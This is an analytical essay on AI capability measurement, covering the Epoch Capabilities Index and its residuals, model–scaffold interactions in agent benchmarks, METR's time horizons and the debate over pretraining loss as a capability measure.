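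Later data suggests that the difference between developers is real. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than predicted on the image-based GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on software repairs, the reverse of the Claude pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used subject categories instead of a component found by PCA, and reports that most generations of Claude scored higher on software engineering than their general ECI implied, and lower on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

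Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one subject. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The method needs only two benchmarks per subject, so a single unusual result can create a gap of several points between the two scores. A gap that recurs across model generations, like Claude's in software engineering, is much more convincing than a gap in a single model.

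### Which residuals will last

The simplest check is to test the model again on new questions. A model that can answer half of all questions of some kind will score between 40 and 60 per cent on about 95 per cent of random 100-question tests. Rerunning the model on the same 100 questions removes the luck of one run, but those questions may still happen to suit it. An analyst can instead split a benchmark's questions into two halves and calculate every model's residual on each half. If the residuals reflect lasting strengths, models with high residuals on one half should also have high residuals on the other.

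Components need a similar check across models. Sha and Zhao analysed 153 models on the 1,140 programming tasks of BigCodeBench. Eight components passed a parallel analysis, which indicates that they were too large to be pure noise. Sha and Zhao then randomly split the models in half 50 times and compared the components from the two halves. The first component matched well, with an average correlation of 0.86, and the second fairly well, at 0.69. The third and later components averaged below 0.5, which makes them too unstable to use for forecasts.

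Correlated residuals suggest a shared skill, as when the same models do unexpectedly well on several computer-use tests. But removing the general score creates some correlations by itself. If the general score is a plain average of k equally noisy benchmarks, the residuals of any two will correlate at −1/(k − 1) even when nothing else links them. That correlation is −0.5 with three benchmarks, which could easily be mistaken for a real trade-off, but only −0.09 with twelve.

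Even the direction of a correlation can depend on which models are in the sample. Among 188 mostly well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, it was about 0.5. Differences in model size explain much of the reversal but not all, because the negative correlation among the 188 models barely changed when Sha and Zhao controlled for size.

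The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the second component separates school arithmetic and simple coding from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Krakauer interprets this as a contrast between execution and reasoning. But the first pair is also easier than the second, and the analysis used raw percentages, so the split may reflect only difficulty. Burnham's second component contrasts a quite different set of tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test sets that cover too few of the relevant abilities.

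Residuals that follow how developers trained their models are easier to trust, because they have a plausible cause. Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in leaderboard scores by benchmark, model architecture, contributor (whoever submitted the model) and type of training. Adding up their estimates gives the following shares:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 43% |
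| Some groups of models score higher overall | 27% |
| Some groups do unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks | 15% |
| Unexplained | 15% |

The third row consists of interactions, in which the effect of one condition depends on another. This row matters most here because a general score can account for the second row but not the third. Type of training accounted for 1.9 per cent of the variation through overall differences and 4.9 per cent through its interaction with the benchmark, so it changed models' profiles more than their general level. The leaderboard had few models for many combinations, so the finer divisions are uncertain.

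Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did better than their general factor predicted on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (reliability 0.99). They did worse than predicted on MuSR, but that estimate had a reliability of only 0.47. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may slightly impair looser kinds of reasoning. That is possible, but developers who use this training may also differ in other ways that affect the scores.

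### Adding people to the scale

The patterns that a general score misses are much easier to see when people take the same tests as models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected human results in which science and engineering graduates scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI, while highly skilled people from other fields scored 22 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance. Many models instead do better on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI. The ECI can't represent this reversal because its formula gives each benchmark only one difficulty.

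When the lab added people to the one-number index anyway, average people ranked above experts in their own fields. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are hard for models, so their high scores counted as evidence of great capability. After the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, the order looked sensible, with average people at 0.55 units and experts at 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most expert groups also moved back above average people when the lab filled some gaps in the data with guesses, so missing data was part of the problem.

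The lab's later version, from August 2026, gives each model or group of people four abilities. Each benchmark has four positive weights, and a test-taker's expected logit is the weighted sum of its abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, with an adjustment for guessing. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one. The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

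- fluid intelligence, for abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, for GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry
- agentic capabilities, for long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index
- legacy question answering, for older tests that models have nearly maxed out

The scores fill only 6 per cent of the table, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. To make the runs agree, the lab added the assumptions that experts had to be at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family was expected to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

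To compare versions, the lab estimated the probability each would give to every score it had not seen, then added up the logarithms. Higher totals are better, and the table shows how far each version's total falls below the full version's.

| Version | Shortfall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1,000 | 33 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | 191 | 14 |
| Four abilities, no assumptions | 107 | 18 |

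This is a large improvement over using one ability. People supplied only about fifty of the scores, so they are unlikely to account for all of the improvement, and models alone probably differ in several ways too. But the comparison favours extra abilities because the lab treated each thinking-effort setting as a separate model. When it hid one score, a nearly identical model's score on the same benchmark often remained in the table. The average test-taker also had only about six scores, which is very few for estimating four abilities.

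Agentic capability has the most support from other analyses. It resembles the positive side of Burnham's second component, although different benchmarks define it best. Zhu removed release-date trends from another company's test results, extracted three factors, and also found that the four professional-work benchmarks grouped together. This finding is suggestive at best, because parallel analysis had supported only one factor in that data and the estimates were imprecise.

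Legacy question answering is the hardest of the four to interpret as an ability. Nobody had run its most typical benchmarks on models released after mid-2024, so recent models' values on it come mostly from the assumption that new releases improve. Legacy question answering may therefore reflect a test's age more than any skill. The lab suggests running the old benchmarks on current models to check this.

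## Experiments that vary model, task and working conditions together

A model's score also depends on its working conditions, such as the prompt, the time it has to think and the tools it can use. For tasks that take many steps, one important condition is the scaffold, also called a harness. This is the program that runs the model in a loop, decides what text it sees, carries out its actions and stops it at the end. Researchers who test several models on several tasks under several conditions can divide each score into parts:

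score = average + model effect + task effect + condition effect + (model × task) + (model × condition) + (task × condition) + (model × task × condition) + run-to-run variation

A model's effect is its average minus the overall average. Task and condition effects are defined the same way. The terms in brackets are interactions, where × marks a combination, not multiplication. Each interaction is what remains after subtracting the simpler terms.

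In this invented example, two models attempt the same tasks with two scaffolds:

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B | 56 | 62 | 59 |
| Average | 48 | 66 | 57 |

Model A's effect is −2 and the elaborate scaffold's is +9, so adding them to the average of 57 predicts a score of 64 for that pair. The actual score is 70, so the interaction is +6. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction and traces it to a 1963 study by Finlay and Wilkinson, who compared how barley varieties grew at different sites.

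Now suppose that a leaderboard tests both models only with the simple scaffold, where B leads by 16 points. Four of those points are B's average lead over both scaffolds and the other twelve come from the interaction, but the two can't be separated using the leaderboard alone. A general score calculated from it would count all 16 points as capability. It would also wrongly forecast that B wins with the elaborate scaffold, where A leads by 8. Adding a hundred more tasks wouldn't help if both models still used the simple scaffold.

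### How much the scaffold changes

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared with only one scaffold, so for most of them the data could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Bulut therefore also analysed 35 runs in which 10 models and 10 scaffolds overlapped. In these runs, the model accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14 per cent and the pairing for 5 per cent. With so few runs, the intervals were wide, from 2 to 39 per cent for the scaffold's share and from 2 to 14 per cent for the pairing's. The shares were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with 88 per cent for the model, 8 per cent for the scaffold and 4 per cent for the pairing.

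The pairing's share also includes random variation between runs and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of a scaffold, so the true interaction may be smaller. Earlier analyses disagreed about whether the interaction exists. According to Bulut, Ge and colleagues found that model and scaffold effects simply add up, while Liu and colleagues found clear interactions in six of nine comparisons.

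The five per cent share is small because these models ranged from very weak to very strong, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 logits. The pairing effects had a standard deviation of about 0.56 logits, which is enough to move a score of 50 per cent to 64 or 36. Among models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the same pairing effects would vary more than the models' overall strength.

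Bulut compared two models on the same two scaffolds in 15 cases. Which model did better depended on the scaffold in only two cases, both with small gaps. The best scaffold varied more from model to model. One built by the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53 per cent, but GPT-4o scored only 26 per cent with it and 38 or 39 per cent with two others.

Systems on public leaderboards differ in many ways at once, so a controlled experiment is more convincing. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, with the same computing set-up and time limit. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores, and no scaffold was best for every model and kind of task. When Gemma 4 26B had to find facts in long patient histories, it scored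 77 per cent in the Codex scaffold and 49 per cent in ZeroClaw. On clinical calculations, it scored 9 per cent in Codex and 13 per cent in a third scaffold, Hermes.

Some of this variation has little to do with medical ability. A model scores zero on a question if it doesn't give an answer, even if it had worked the answer out. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often the model answered than in how well it scored on the questions it answered in every scaffold.

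Other experiments found that the scaffold had a much smaller effect. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a hierarchy. Changing the scaffold moved the average score by less than one point, while the nine models' averages spanned 27 points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), swapping the scaffold changed the outcome on about 13 per cent of a set of hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Swapping the model changed the outcome on about 26 per cent. When one scaffold beat the other on a task in the first run, it did so again in the second about as often as chance would predict.

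Small experiments can produce convincing interactions by luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. But the paper tested each combination on only 15 tasks, once each, so one task could change a score by nearly seven percentage points.

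### More tasks or more scaffolds

When interactions are real, the remedy is to test with more scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, derived how reliable a ranking of models could be with an unlimited number of tasks:

reliability = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vᵢ/n)

Vₘ is the variance between models, Vᵢ is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.75 with three.

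On nine agent benchmarks, the estimated reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. The lowest figure came from Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, where adding unlimited tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. But each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are very uncertain. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the measure of how similar the order of models was across scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

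Hardy and colleagues also calculated a general score that allowed for these interactions. It matched the order of the models on four left-out benchmarks better than a plain average of the nine benchmarks did, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 compared with 0.46, though three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models. Interactions therefore don't necessarily rule out a general score, but they are a reason to calculate it from varied conditions.

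### Thinking time, information and prompts

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied five features of an agent, including the model, its reasoning effort and the information it had, on three scientific tasks. The information the agent had mattered most on all three tasks. Reasoning effort explained only about 1 per cent of the variance after allowing for the other features. The interaction between information and model explained 4 per cent on predicting promoters (stretches of DNA that start gene activity) and 13 per cent on predicting how RNA folds. These figures cover only runs that finished, so they leave out any effect on whether an agent finishes.

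*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two agents, Codex and Claude Code, at increasing levels of reasoning effort. As effort rose, both used more tokens and wrote longer programs, but their performance improved only on some metrics. If extra effort worked by raising a variable that governs performance, the metrics that depend on that variable should have improved together.

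An experiment can also set a condition that doesn't affect the work. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) varied the model, scaffold and tool interface independently on one software task. The tools the agents called often differed from the tools available to them, so researchers who record only the available tools could credit a result to a tool that no agent used.

The same prompt can help one model and harm another. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested prompts on problems about competing firms choosing where to locate. An instruction to commit to explicit premises raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score by 0.21 and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. The suggested explanation is that the instruction interfered with deliberation GPT-5-mini already does internally. The study used only eight questions and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), so the result needs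 to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose a prompt.

### Tasks that need several abilities

Interactions between models and tasks arise when a task needs more than one ability. Suppose a job involves reading an engineering drawing and then doing a calculation. One model gets the reading right 90 per cent of the time and the calculation 50 per cent of the time. Another gets each right 70 per cent of the time. Both average 70 per cent on separate tests of the two skills, but if errors in the two steps are independent, the first model completes 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of jobs and the second completes 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent.

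How much an improvement helps also depends on which skill improves. The uneven model's average would rise by five points if its calculation improved from 50 to 60 per cent, or if its reading improved from 90 to 100 per cent. The first change would raise its success on the whole job to 54 per cent, and the second only to 50 per cent.

Psychometricians call this a non-compensatory model, because being good at one skill can't make up for being bad at the other. Skill at arithmetic can't correct a measurement that the AI model misread. In a compensatory model, such as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's index with four abilities, one ability can stand in for another, as when a student derives a formula they have forgotten. A single general score works best when tasks are compensatory and give the abilities similar weights. It works less well for jobs with several necessary steps, because it can't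 show which step an AI model is likely to fail.

A long task may require a hundred correct steps. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the task 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but it would complete the task only 13 per cent of the time.

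Agents that notice their mistakes can do better than this. If the 98 per cent model repairs half of its errors before they cause harm, it performs like the 99 per cent model. Skill at checking its own work could therefore help a model a great deal on long tasks while adding almost nothing to its scores on short ones.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Some interactions depend on the units of the scores. Suppose a better scaffold raises a weak model from 50 to 73 per cent and a strong one from 88 to 95. In percentage points, the weak model gains 23 and the strong one 7, so the scaffold seems to suit the weak model better. In logits, each model gains about 1 and the interaction disappears.

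The long-task example needs a different conversion. In logits, the 99 and 98 per cent models are 0.75 apart on a task with 10 steps and 1.33 apart on one with 100. But if s is the chance of finishing the task, n the number of steps and r the reliability of each step, then

ln(−ln s) = ln n + ln(−ln r)

On this scale, where higher values mean more failures, the effects of length and model add together, so the two models are 0.70 apart at any length.

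Such a conversion cannot remove a crossed ranking. Model B beat Model A with the simple scaffold and lost to it with the elaborate one, and both results hold on any scale that keeps higher scores higher. The prompt's opposite effects on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini would also remain. Loftus (1978), in *On Interpretation of Interactions*, warned psychologists that many of the interactions they relied on could disappear on another scale, while crossed ones could not.

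Bulut's forecasts suggest that measuring performance in logits instead of percentages removes part of the interaction between models and scaffolds. For 36 runs that paired a known model with a known scaffold for the first time, adding the model and scaffold effects in logits gave an average error of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for adding them in raw percentages. The logit method also handled uneven data better, so the change of scale may not explain the whole improvement. Averaging the same model's other runs, regardless of scaffold, gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold didn't help much.

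*Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (Luce and Tukey, 1964) gives conditions under which the order of results is enough to show that two effects add on some scale, with no interaction between them. For models and tasks, the order of the models must be the same on every task, and the order of the tasks must be the same for every model. Also, for any three models A, B and C and three tasks x, y and z, if A does at least as well on y as B does on x, and B does at least as well on z as C does on y, then A must do at least as well on z as C does on x. This must hold if the effects add, because summing A + y ≥ B + x and B + z ≥ C + y gives A + z ≥ C + x.

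If these rules hold, along with some technical conditions, the scale has equal units, and only its zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The ECI breaks the rule about the order of tasks, because its slopes make ARC-AGI harder than WeirdML for a model scoring 140 but easier for a model scoring 150.

### METR's time horizon

METR is the research group behind the time-horizon benchmark. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve for each agent. In its simplest form, the curve is

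chance of success = σ(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time, b sets how steep the curve is, and h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6, the agent should complete 65 per cent of half-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks.

A model with 99 per cent reliability per step has a 50 per cent horizon of 69 steps, and one with 98 per cent has a horizon of 34. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. If errors fell by half every few months, the horizon would grow exponentially even though accuracy on a single step barely changed.

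METR (2026) points out that a model's 80 per cent horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it rarely solves. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so extra successes on long tasks make it flatter, which lowers the predicted success on short tasks even if the model is no worse at them.

The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. A flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of time predicted results left out of the fit better than a straight line did. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A modest gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also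 a tenfold increase, takes much more improvement.

Fithian's curve improves the link between time and average difficulty, but a task's length still doesn't fully measure its difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Some long tasks are just tedious, while a short one may depend on an idea that the model never finds. Two models with equal horizons could therefore succeed on quite different tasks.

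The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent across the analyses. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts all the horizons together without changing their growth rate. But if METR used stronger experts on harder tasks, the error would vary with task length and could change the growth rate too. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

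METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by March it was warning that its results had become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one mistake in the fitting method lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

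### Whether capability has equal units

Suppose three successive models have horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours. The second improvement is ten times as large as the first in minutes, but the two are equal in doublings. On Fithian's curve, the second is larger, but not necessarily exactly ten times as large. All three scales put the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the order alone which one measures the size of an improvement correctly.

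This is the basis for an argument that capability has no scale with equal units. Every point on the ECI represents the same amount of capability only under the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, so a gain from 140 to 150 need not be the same size as a gain from 160 to 170.

Claims about the speed of progress depend the most on how the scale spaces the models. For example, Ho and colleagues found faster progress after April 2024 by comparing gains among weaker models with gains among stronger ones. A different spacing could make that change look larger or smaller without altering the models' order.

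Under Luce and Tukey's theory, equal units would be more than a convention if model and task effects added up on some scale. Models rank in different orders on different tasks, and except where noise causes the reversals, this rules out such a scale for benchmarks in general. A narrower set of similar tasks might still have one. Even then, the units would measure success on those tasks, not practical value, so a one-unit gain could transform a programmer's work at one point on the scale and make almost no difference at another.

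Short-range forecasts don't need a scale with equal units. A forecaster who converts benchmark scores into a general score and back with the same curve can predict a missing result even if the general scale is unevenly spaced. Extending a trend for several years is riskier, because a straight line on one scale becomes a curve on another. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible models to METR's results. The models match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

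## Changes in training that move one measure and not another

Training changes the model itself, while a new prompt or scaffold changes only the conditions in which the model works, so training offers a more direct test of whether one number determines performance. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward says that one variable causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. The source of the change then shouldn't matter. If a general score determines performance, then on any given task, ten points gained from better data must have the same effect as ten points gained from a larger network.

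Total cholesterol fails this test in an example from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. The total is mostly the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, and in the example one kind promotes heart disease while the other protects against it. Two diets could both raise the total by 20 points and have opposite effects on the heart. Doctors can still use the total to predict heart disease among people with a typical mix, but they can't predict the effect of raising it without knowing which kind would rise.

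In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without a trusted one to check them against, as the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Regnault assumed only that an object has one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Two sound thermometers in the same bath must then agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air thermometers. A lasting disagreement means that at least one instrument is wrong or is measuring something else, but agreement doesn't prove that an instrument is right, since a whole type could share an error.

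Researchers now have two very different measures of AI capability. The ECI is calculated from finished models' benchmark scores, while pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its developers turn it into a product. If both measure the same quantity, they must rank models in the same order, and models with equal loss must have equal ECI scores, within the error of each measure. The two don't need to share a unit or change in proportion.

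### Predicting the next token

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text. This produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

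Pretraining loss is the average negative log probability that the base model gives to the correct next token of text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logs are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77. If the model had given the last token a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 2.23, because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

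Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.15, so some writers call the loss "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 2.15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Better prediction also means better compression, because a code can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A loss of 0.77 is about 1.1 bits per token.

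Early evidence suggested that a model's loss might determine how well it performs on tests. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at many points during training. A small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less, and models with the same loss performed about equally on 12 English and Chinese tests. On some harder tests, models of every size stayed near the guessing level until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then began to improve.

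But Du and colleagues held the data fixed across all of those models, along with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied the data as well, using small training runs that combined model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In these runs, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while improvements in the recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

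Patel and Han also couldn't use loss to compare their models. A model trained on carefully filtered textbooks may predict messy web pages worse than a model trained on such pages, and still do better on an exam. They instead used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, accepting that these were noisier than loss.

### Pachocki's case

OpenAI tracked this number privately for years before publishing any of it. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the company's researchers, explains that they test models on OpenAI's own code because they know it has never been public. If a model had seen the test text in training, it could have memorised it. One researcher mentions a joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

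In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a public case for loss as a measure. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If he is right, falling loss should bring new abilities, including ones nobody has written a test for. Loss would also keep its meaning however much of the research AI systems did themselves, whereas a limit on computing power would not, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing.

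Pachocki published the losses of 13 models along with the argument. Overfeed.news reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 per cent.

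According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took these results as rare inside evidence that pre-training is still improving.

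Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to train a model below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to current monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

The mathematics results are suggestive, but they show only one threshold being crossed once. OpenAI also changed its post-training between GPT-4 and the GPT-6 models, so the series can't separate the effect of the lower loss from that of the newer post-training. Don't Worry About the Vase also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses.

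### Equal loss, very different scores

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on RL. Large-scale RL has greatly raised capability while barely changing loss, so he thinks loss misses much of what makes models capable.

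Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI, a measure of capability. That 22-point gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the ECI's scale. A gain of that size would raise a WeirdML score of 20 per cent to about 59 per cent.

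The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) makes a similar comparison with o1, and attributes the scores to an index that Anthropic keeps internally. The choice of index makes little difference here. An older ECI table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has almost the same gap:

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | ECI |
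|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Lower than GPT-4o's | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 147 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Close to GPT-4's | 152 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal losses but ECI scores 26 points apart. GPT-4.5 is even harder to explain with a single quantity, because its loss is lower than o1's, which should make it more capable, yet its ECI is five points lower. A nonlinear conversion between the two measures could explain uneven gaps, but not a reversed order. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the reversal, since Epoch AI's intervals for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o1 (140 to 144) don't overlap.

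Part of this result is true by definition. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before RL, so two products built on the same base model share the same loss regardless of later training. GPT-4o and o3 still show that developers can raise performance enormously through training that this measure doesn't cover, which is enough to rule out pretraining loss as the one variable that governs performance. The comparison doesn't show that RL leaves a model's predictions of text unchanged.

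Pachocki could reply that if post-training harnesses intelligence that pretraining created, loss could still measure that intelligence while the ECI measures how much of it users can use. This position is coherent and fits his request for "other measurements" beside loss. But he would be giving up much of loss's value for forecasting, since it would have been almost no help in predicting o3's benchmark scores from GPT-4o's.

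Loss does better in a test on more models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A weighted sum of loss and release date, fitted to the reasoning models' ECI, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). This was about half (52 per cent, interval 35 to 75) of the total improvement in the best downloadable models, which was 13.3 points a year.

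Nineteen models is a small sample, and the 90 per cent figure is for the same models that Ivanov used for the fit. The release date also reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, not only RL. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if loss were an important cause among several, and forecasts based on loss alone would become less accurate every year.

The other candidate is general capability, which may be a single governing variable that pretraining and RL both raise. Testing this requires comparing their effects on individual tasks, and OpenAI's launch announcements allow a rough comparison that starts from GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4o scored 38 per cent, GPT-4.5 about 62 and o1 about 47. On a competition-mathematics exam from 2024, GPT-4o scored roughly 10 per cent, GPT-4.5 about 37 and o1 about 74. More pretraining (GPT-4.5) improved factual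 recall more than RL (o1) did, but RL improved mathematics more.

Both kinds of training improved both skills, so their benefits were fairly broad. But if a single variable governed both skills, the model that gained more in mathematics should also have gained more in recalling facts. As with cholesterol, the effect of a higher general score on a particular task depends on how the developer raised it. Two benchmarks and three old models are weak evidence, and o1 could also think for longer before answering. A proper test would use many benchmarks and give every model the same thinking time.

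### Accelerations at different times

The two measures also date the acceleration of AI progress differently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's series for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

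Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the fitting method. One likely reason for the wide range is that there was barely a trend before the break. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as a decline of 0.022 a year would produce over that whole period, so the slope depends heavily on the first few models.

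OpenAI's loss accelerated in early 2026, but the ECI did not, and neither did the METR Capability Index, METR's own general score, which Kinniment and colleagues set out that November. The ECI had accelerated in April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

OpenAI's models gained very roughly 17 ECI points a year in two periods when their loss fell at very different rates. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, they gained about 22 points in 15 months while loss hardly moved. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, they gained another 19 points in a little over a year, a period that includes the steepest part of the fall in loss. GPT-4o's score is uncertain by several points, but the two rates of gain do not differ by anything close to a factor of seven.

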